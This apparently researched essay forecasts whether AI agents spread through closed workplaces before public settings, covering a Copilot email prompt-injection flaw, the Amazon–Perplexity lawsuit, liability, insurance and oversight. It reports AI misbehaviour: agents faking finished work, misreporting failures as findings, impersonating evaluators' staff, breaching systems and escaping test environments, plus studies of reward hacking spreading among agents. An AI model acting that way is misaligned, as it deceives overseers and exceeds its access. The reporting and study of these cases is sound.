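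The company in the table owns the agent, the records and the computers, but it doesn't control what outsiders write in the emails they send it. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email that would later make Copilot pass internal information back to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

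Many companies' agents are exposed in the same way. Some, for example, start work whenever an email arrives. One argument that agents will spread through closed workplaces first is that few outsiders can reach a company's agent. That is true if the agent reads only the firm's own ledgers, but a lot of office work involves reading invoices, job applications or customers' complaints, which come from outsiders.

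Developers can keep lowering the success rate of attacks through training, and deployers can lower the loss from a successful one by narrowing the agent's access. This supports the public-first view less than its supporters might expect. The careful shopper already loses very little to attacks, so the largest savings would go to companies whose agents read text written by outsiders.

### Websites that refuse agents

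A company can give an agent access to its own database without anyone's permission, but a personal agent needs permission from each shop it visits, and the largest online shop in the United States has refused.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of entering the store covertly (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued on 4 November, alleging computer fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

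The dispute centres on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would show when a shopper had switched on the agent. Amazon wanted one that did, so that it could block the agent.

A federal judge in California granted Amazon a temporary order against Comet on 9 March 2026, after calling the question close. The order never took effect, because an appeals court paused it a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court threw out the order on 4 August.

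The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Smith explained why the court concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon and the agent is her tool. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and requests Amazon's pages as any browser would. The agent sends pictures of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers.

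The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an agent. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Its expert had described several security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

The ruling is narrow. It does not decide whether a developer that controlled its agent more closely would itself be accessing the site, or whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other ways. It leaves Amazon free to set rules for customers through its terms of service. The court let the decision stand on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

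Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then changed its argument, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from its agent. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking conditions they had accepted.

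Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, skips the personalised parts of the shop and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent never sees those details.

The August ruling may protect Meta less than it protects Perplexity. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) stresses that the ruling concerns agents on a shopper's own machine. Muse's browser runs on a virtual machine that Meta provides, so the computer that contacts Amazon is arguably Meta's. That design keeps a misbehaving agent away from its owner's files, but it could put Meta in a situation the judges did not rule on.

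Amazon also has a commercial motive. Goswami (2026) argues in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that retailers like Amazon want people to look at their pages so they can sell advertising and suggest extra purchases. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle sees no advertisements, or ignores them. Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed Muse.

Besides resisting Muse and Comet, Amazon has asked two of OpenAI's web crawlers to stay out of its site. The request is in a file that is not legally binding, according to eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents.

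Payment networks have been more willing to admit agents, provided the agents identify themselves. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, lets an approved agent pay with a digital token tied to that agent and to what its user has allowed. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets shops distinguish approved agents from other bots. Amazon wanted the same kind of identification from Perplexity. Identification makes an agent easier to trust but also easier to block, so developers have little reason to identify their agents unless shops promise to let them in.

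Website blocking explains only a small part of why agents make so few purchases. If Amazon admitted agents and they made as large a share of purchases there as elsewhere, their overall share would still be well under 1%. Blocking will matter more if agents become good enough that people want to use them for most of their shopping.

Better models won't make retailers less likely to block agents, since Amazon, for example, would lose advertising revenue even to an agent that made no mistakes. Retailers and agent developers could reduce the blocking by agreeing on who identifies whom and how to split the revenue. Meta's plan to charge businesses a fee on Muse's purchases makes such agreements harder, because a shop would pay for a customer it might have had anyway. If shops keep refusing, closed workplaces will stay ahead even after agents become reliable, though companies can face the same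 refusals when their agents order parts from suppliers' websites.

### Who pays for a mistake

In an early ruling on a company's chatbot, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812 in February 2024. Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

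The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent. But the same rule applied to agents would make errors more expensive for a company that expects its customers to bear the losses. The firm in the earlier invented example made money on an unreliable agent once customers bore most of each loss. Under the tribunal's rule, it would keep that agent away from customers until the agent made fewer mistakes.

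A California law in force since January 2026 makes Air Canada's kind of defence harder to use. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, including the defendant's fault where the law requires it.

Personal agents are a harder case, because the person who gives the order also suffers from the mistake. American law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, which helps someone whose card number is stolen. It is much less clear that the cap helps a woman whose agent books a hotel in the wrong Portland, since she did authorise the agent to book. If she also approved the booking when the agent showed it to her, she can hardly argue that it was unauthorised. An approval step therefore catches some errors but shifts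 the cost of the rest onto the user.

The appeals court described Comet as a tool in the shopper's hands, which suggests the same conclusion, though the judges expressly declined to decide who pays in such cases. For now, a user's best protection is what the shop or payment company offers voluntarily, such as the refunds available on purchases Muse makes through Link.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will give individuals more protection against some losses caused by AI agents. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Makers are liable for defects that injure someone, damage property or destroy private data, and the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. An agent that wipes a family's photo collection could fall under the directive. Purely financial losses, such as those from an agent buying the wrong flight, are not covered,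 so the directive excludes the mistakes a personal agent is most likely to make.

Some insurers have been backing away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to offer exclusions of their own. These exclusions show that insurers are unsure how to price the risk, but because they are optional, they don't show how many companies have lost cover.

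*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether insurance would speed AI adoption. The simulated market had 300 firms in 11 industries, four AI suppliers, four private insurers and a public-style backstop, and it ran for 300 simulated days. A small language model made each firm's decisions about buying AI and insurance. To decide what went wrong and how badly, the researchers had a real agent carry out 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, on isolated computers.

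| Result, average of three runs | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 84.38% | 74.97% |
| Bankrupt firms, out of 300 | 1.33 | 4.33 |

These figures come from a simulation and are not evidence of how real firms behave. Much of the effect follows from the simulation's design. An uninsured loss strengthens a firm's memory of danger and a paid claim weakens it, so insured firms were always likely to keep using AI. The simulation also holds constant the tendency of insured firms to become careless, one of the main reasons insurance can fail. Even without insurance, three quarters of the simulated firms ended up using AI, about three times the share of American businesses that do so in the latest Census data.

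The model's reasoning still holds for some firms. Premiums have to cover claims and the insurer's costs, so insurance doesn't reduce the average loss. But suppose a small firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an agent's error that costs $2 million. Its average loss is $2,000 a year, so a $3,000 premium costs more than it saves on average, but it protects the firm from a loss that would ruin it. A multinational could absorb the same loss. Cheaper insurance would therefore help smaller firms most, and would do little for someone buying printer ink.

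Insurers would probably also ask for logs, spending limits and backups before offering a good price, as they ask for sprinklers in a warehouse. Companies can provide these safeguards most easily for agents that work on the company's own records. So insurance may at first widen the lead of closed workplaces, and may cover agents that deal with customers only once insurers have seen enough claims to set a price.

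## A forecast by kind of work

Attacks, blocked websites and liability hardly affect an agent that tidies a firm's own ledgers, but they greatly hinder one that answers strangers. A single date for the spread of agents would be wrong for most of the work they do, so the forecast below treats seven kinds of work separately.

So that the forecast can be checked later, "wide use" begins when one in five possible deployers has an agent doing that kind of work every month as normal business, not as a trial. An agent with an approval step still counts. The possible deployers are American firms with at least 250 employees, American adults for personal errands, and active projects for software. Each probability covers both the order and the dates, so a row's forecast is wrong if the other setting reaches wide use first or if neither reaches it in time.

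| Kind of work | Where wide use comes first | When | Probability | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Neither: private and public code within six months of each other | By the end of 2026 | 85% | Cost of checking a change |
| Back-office work | Systems that only a company's staff write to, before those that take in outsiders' documents | 2027 to mid-2028 | 70% | Cost of preparing the records |
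| Customer service | Behind the company's own staff, before agents that settle requests with customers | 2027 to 2028 | 55% | Loss from uncaught errors |
| Personal shopping and errands | The open web, before company purchasing from approved suppliers | Mid-2027 to 2028 | 65% | Whether large shops admit agents |
| Open-ended professional projects | Inside firms, before work sold to strangers | 2027 to 2028 | 60% | Cost of checking the result |
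| Dealings between agents of unrelated organisations | Members' networks with a common contract, before the open web | 2028 to 2030 | 45% | Who pays for a bad deal |
| Regulated decisions in health, law and finance | Inside licensed firms, with a professional signing, before agents that serve the public directly | 2027 to 2029 | 75% | Liability of whoever signs |

GitHub could settle the forecast in the software row by publishing agents' share of private and public projects separately. Most of the other rows can be scored only if surveys ask who writes the material that an agent reads.

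The forecast is most certain for software because agents are already used there, and the only doubt comes from the lack of separate figures for private and public code. Regulated work is nearly as certain to see agents spread through closed workplaces first, since the law usually requires a licensed person to sign. Test results also support this. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best agent scored 75.5% on tasks from banking, corporate law and consulting that take a professional several hours. (Mercor sells the services of such professionals.) An agent at that level can prepare a file but is far from good enough to decide it alone.

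Errands depend less on better models. Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*) thinks Anthropic's strongest public model is not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most household uses. But the agents are slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, at roughly 40 minutes per task. A shopper may not mind the wait while doing something else. One in five American adults is more than 50 million people, over five times as many as had set up Muse by October. They will want to keep using the shops they already use.

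### Customer service

In both arrangements, customers write the text that the agent reads, but in only one of them an employee checks the agent's answer before it reaches the customer. That employee can delete a wrong promise before anyone relies on it.

Companies have withdrawn many customer-facing agents, which suggests that agents will spread among staff first. But companies save more when an agent replaces the employee, and they have shown that they will try this early. In the earlier hypothetical example, raising the success rate from 90% to 92% turned the firm's loss into a small profit. One new generation of models could bring that improvement, and many firms would then switch to customer-facing agents within the same year.

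There is a 30% chance that agents settling requests directly with customers reach wide use first, and a 15% chance that neither arrangement reaches it by the end of 2028.

### Dealings between agents

A haulier's agent might rebook a delivery with a port's agent, or a shopper's agent might bargain with a shop's. Dealings like these are slow to start because both sides need an agent. If one firm in five has an agent that can negotiate, and firms trade at random, both sides have one in only 4% of deals.

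A members' network avoids that problem, because its members join together and its contract can state who pays when an agent agrees to something its owner never wanted. On the open web, the other agent belongs to a stranger who may gain from misleading yours. Agents can misbehave even when no criminal controls them. An entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three incidents in October 2026 in which agents in an outside safety evaluation probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

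The 45% is low mainly because this kind of work may not be needed. Most shopping agents already buy through pages built for people, and a port's website may work well enough for the haulier's agent. There is a 35% chance that neither setting reaches wide use by the end of 2030, and a 20% chance that the open web comes first, most likely through the payment networks' schemes for identifying agents.

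### Open-ended projects and the Remote Labor Index

The best measure of open-ended work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built to test whether agents can complete paid projects from start to finish. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The work ranges from architecture and 3D modelling to audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

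In October 2025 the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5% on projects. The Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). About two thirds of the year's gain came in the last four months.

The best agent's odds of success rose 27-fold, from one success for every 39 failures to seven for every ten failures. Another year at that rate would bring its score to 95%. That is probably too fast, because some of the improvement came from changes that developers can't repeat every year. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center added a second agent that inspected the work as a harsh client would and sent it back for correction. It also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, against $50 for the other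 models. A score of 70% by the end of 2027 would still be a large increase.

Agents do worse on work that needs an organisation's own knowledge. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average, and a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models also fell short of the employee standard in November.

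The two results are consistent if freelance briefs suit agents because the client has already written down everything the agent needs. That would be a reason to expect agents to spread through freelance marketplaces first. Another reason is that an individual who wants a logo can judge the finished logo.

But the need to check work is a stronger reason to expect closed workplaces to come first. In one 3D modelling project, according to 新智元, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of the finished object, and only someone who opened the model file could tell. AI judges couldn't replace human ones because they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. A firm that employs a 3D designer can catch such fakes, but a private client often can't. The chance that marketplaces come first is about 15%, which leaves a 25% chance that agents reach wide use in neither setting by the end of 2028.

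### What falling prices change

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The decline slows from about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

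A 13-fold cut in the price of running a model hardly matters for routine work. The hypothetical back-office agent cost 50 cents per task to run and gained $15.70, so the cut would add 46 cents to that gain. Checking and mistakes cost far more than the model. A reader called Mira likewise predicted, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, that the price of a completed, checkable task would fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

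For large projects, the price matters a lot. Suppose a company gives an agent a project worth $600, the average in the Remote Labor Index. The company spends $150 on the agent and $100 on checking the work, and pays a person the full $600 if the agent fails.

| Case | Average gain per project |
|---|---|
| Agent succeeds 41.3% of the time | −$2 |
| Same, with the agent 13 times cheaper | $136 |
| Agent succeeds 60% of the time, at the old price | $110 |
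| First case, but one failure in ten passes the check and costs $3,000 | −$143 |

A year of falling prices would thus make the project worthwhile even if agents stopped improving, unless errors slip through.

The newest models' prices, however, fall slowly. Anthropic cut Fable's price by 20% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that a task on one coding test cost an average of $6.72 at the model's "High" setting and $44.70 at its maximum setting, which scored worse than a cheaper one. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks, and they expect AI's impact to become more uneven across the economy.

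Price therefore gives companies a head start, since they can pay $150 for a valuable project today. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the same quality would cost about $12 next year and under a dollar the year after, cheap enough for a free consumer app. That suggests a lead of one or two years, close to the 15 months by which large companies led the public in wide use.

### What the three precedents predict

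Driverless vehicles, industrial robots and chatbots suggest different courses for agents. This forecast separates three: a long lead for closed settings, a short lead for closed settings, and no order by setting. Closed settings lead if agents reach wide use there at least six months before they do in open settings, in four or more of the seven kinds of work. The lead is long if its median across those kinds exceeds three years, and short otherwise. Any other result counts as no order by setting. The end of 2031 is a reasonable date to judge the forecast.

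The percentages below are judgements about how likely each course would be if agents resembled that precedent alone.

| Precedent | Closed first, long delay | Closed first, short delay | No order by setting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | 35% | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| Industrial robots | 75% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Chatbots | 5% | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| Weighted average | 28% | 40% | 32% | |
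| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 30% | |

Chatbots get the most weight, 45%, because agents share their models, often their apps, and their low starting costs. They would deserve more if they took actions. Vehicles come close behind because they do act, although much of the mines' long lead over cities came from hardware and city-by-city mapping that software doesn't need.

Robots get only 15% of the weight because agents don't have a robot's upfront cost and, unlike a robot bought in 1995, improve every few months. The robots' record is still the best guide to what it costs to prepare a workplace, so it matters most in the back-office row.

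The forecast differs from the weighted average because agents now have a short record of their own. Large companies led the public by months rather than decades, and prices are falling fast enough to shrink a lead that comes from cost. Both facts shift probability from the long delay to the short one. But the lead in deep use may reach three and a half years, which is a reason not to lower the probability of the long delay further.

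### Other forecasts

Most published forecasts of agent adoption give a total for one market, not the order in which settings will adopt agents. In 2025 the technology advisory firm Gartner predicted that agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person by 2029, and that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Both predictions could come true if companies fail often and try again, which is roughly the pattern in the withdrawals of customer-facing agents. The 80% figure is more optimistic than the customer service row, although "common" issues may mean only the easy ones. Gartner also forecast that agents will make at least 15% of daily work decisions by 2028, which is hard to use because nobody counts those decisions.

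Morgan Stanley expected agents to account for 10% to 20% of American online spending by 2030. To reach that range from about 0.4% of purchases in November 2026, their share would have to double every nine to eleven months. That pace is plausible and slower than either growth rate assumed earlier for deep use.

Research on capabilities gives some indirect support. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced less than the digital parts by the end of the decade, much as vehicles lagged software. Hong and colleagues also mention that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to hand over his own job to AI models in February 2026. The models failed every task, but he expected that to change by 2030. By October, Epoch had already partly automated one routine job, making basic charts.

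### Events that would shift the odds by the end of 2027

Each row below starts from the forecast of 20% for a long delay, 50% for a short one and 30% for no order. The shifts overlap, so adding them together would double-count some effects.

| Event by 31 December 2027 | Long delay | Short delay | No order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents make more than 5% of online purchases in Cyber Week 2027 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
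| Agents make less than 1% of them | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| A leading personal agent pays small sums without asking by default, and most users leave it that way | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| One planted instruction takes money from thousands of personal agents | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| A court lets a large retailer exclude agents that shoppers run themselves | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| The best agent stays below 60% on the Remote Labor Index | 30% | 50% | 20% |

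If agents' share of purchases doubled every six months, it would be about 1.6% in Cyber Week 2027, which would not change the odds. If it doubled every three months, it would reach 6.4%. A theft from thousands of agents would change the odds most, because even shoppers who had lost nothing would hear about it the same day.

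## Oversight of agents inside companies, including the AI developers

If agents spread through closed workplaces a year or two before open public settings, many of their first serious mistakes will happen where only the deployer can see them. Suppose an insurer's claims agent misreads one clause and underpays one claim in fifty by $300. If the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 customers lose a total of $600,000. Anyone with the logs could find the pattern in an afternoon, but each customer sees only their own letter, which looks plausible. The insurer gains from the error, so it has little reason to look for it.

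### What the deployer can do

Companies can control their own agents with permissions, logs, approval steps and backups. Permissions are the most dependable because they don't need anyone's attention. An agent without write access to the payments database can't pay the wrong supplier, even if its supervisor is tired.

Approval steps weaken as they become routine. Suppose a supervisor receives 500 requests a week, two of them harmful. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them takes nearly three hours. If she approves half of the harmful ones out of habit, one gets through each week on average. The company could instead send her only the 25 riskiest requests. If those include 80% of the harmful ones, about one in 16 of the requests she sees is harmful, which gives her a reason to read them. If she spends two minutes on each and catches 95% of the harmful ones, she stops about 1.5 a week in 50 minutes.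 This works only if the company can tell in advance which requests are risky.

Logs become less useful for oversight as they grow. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher who thinks agents now generate so much activity that people can't realistically monitor it without more AI. If a company uses a second agent to read the first one's logs, it has two agents to oversee. Backups can restore a database but can't retrieve information that has already left the company.

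### When agents work in teams

These controls mostly deal with one agent at a time, but many companies are starting to run agents in teams. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

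The main job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the software on 100 others, 28 of them with sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average would be at least $1,445. No software could meet both goals, so the result shows which one the agents favoured.

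Teams of agents gave cost more weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with the two weaker models. But when the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the team's results on a different job.

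Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. The coders finished their own parts, but teams less often ran the whole system on real data or fixed the missed cases they found. The table compares other arrangements with the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column adjusts for whether any agent tested the whole system, found harm and tried to fix it.

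| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Extra cases after allowing for testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. Most of the benefit of having one disappears in the last column, which suggests that the role helped by getting someone to test and fix the system. The project manager's safety document seems to have helped by making every coder more cautious. Using both was the most reliable arrangement. The group chat helped with some models and not others, and its average gain could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work did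 not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. The Claude model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew how each run had ended, and on the news job the same behaviours consistently accounted for the gap in only one model. The study covered only Claude models and was funded by an Anthropic fellowship programme, though its results are not favourable to Anthropic.

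In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the test. Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

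Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one agent was told to cheat, and every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

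Warnings worked best when they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut that to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A chat between agents may therefore help only if one of them has the job of raising problems. A company could add that job to the safety lead's duties.

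Vaid's results also suggest starting new tasks with new agents. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time in the same conversation. A new agent working from their notes did so 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents with a clean history. The choice of model mattered even more, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in a real company.

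### AI developers as the furthest case

AI developers use their strongest models internally first. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Using ratings by its own models, the company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

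Anthropic found that in a typical Claude Code session, people still make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Inside the company, decisions about what to do may be shifting to Claude too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, in which Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

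Some of these models may never be released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders know about the model because Anthropic described it in a risk report. In November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reported a debate at both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use, because many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

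Recent failures support the spokesperson's view. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents breached internal systems during testing and then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents escaping from test environments. A test environment is closed only while the agent can't get out of it, and Hugging Face had no part in deciding how secure OpenAI's should be.

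Unlike an insurer's claims agent, an AI developer's agents also help build the next model. Anthropic has warned, according to The Decoder, that if AI systems developed their successors unaided, rare cases of misalignment (behaviour the developers didn't intend) could compound and become harder to understand.

### Rules that reach internal use

Most AI law takes effect when a company releases or sells something. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is an exception. It requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees who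 report serious dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The public can't read those summaries because the law exempts them from California's public records rules. SB 53 also doesn't apply to the insurer in the earlier example, because it trains no frontier models. The EU's AI Act goes further for such companies. Once its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and pricing life insurance, take effect, deployers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

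The AI Act is less clear about developers' internal use. It doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. A recital adds that the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes most of the code for its products would have trouble claiming that exemption, but no court has ruled on this. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, asks signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies itself out of the company.

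### What mines have to report

Mines are closed workplaces, but the law subjects them to outside oversight. An American mine operator must call the federal mine safety agency within 15 minutes of a death or an injury that could kill, and must report other occupational injuries within ten working days. Inspectors visit every surface mine at least twice a year without warning and can order people out of a dangerous area. These rules don't depend on who was driving, so they apply unchanged to driverless trucks.

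Automation still opens a gap in accident-reporting rules. When two trucks with drivers collide at a mine, somebody may be hurt, and the operator then has to file a report. Two driverless trucks can collide without hurting anyone, and the American rules generally don't count that as an accident. Reports therefore fall partly because the mine is safer and partly because nobody is in the trucks to be hurt. Western Australia's mining law has long covered occurrences that could have been serious, even if nobody was hurt. After a driverless truck collided with a water cart with a driver in 2014, the state regulator published its findings so that other mines could learn from them.

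SB 53 has much the same gap as the American mine rules. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar case might not qualify. The European code's wording on cybersecurity breaches fits such a case better.

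### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders now work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, without the legal right of entry that a mine inspector has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to admitting them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he also conceded that in Anthropic's own risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have had company equipment, desks and access to internal tools since October.

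METR freely published its main conclusions in its first major result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know more than before, but for the most important evidence they have to rely on METR's account instead of Anthropic's.

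In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed writing such evaluators into law, along with risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development. One limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). SB 53 requires companies to assess and report internal use, but the waiting period would restrict it directly. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training.

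Before the METR team arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it had no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke. A law could fix the lack of authority but would do less about the closeness. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The team of six is also small for a company that has recruited thousands.

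Karpf (2026) questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb its fixed costs, while the many firms with small custom models can't. That would be a strong objection to putting evaluators in every company that uses agents, but Amodei's outline is for frontier AI.

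*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Product liability does little about internal use, because nobody buys a model that stays inside the company. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over a break-in, but only under other law, such as negligence or the rules against hacking.

### A safer place to learn, or a place to hide failures

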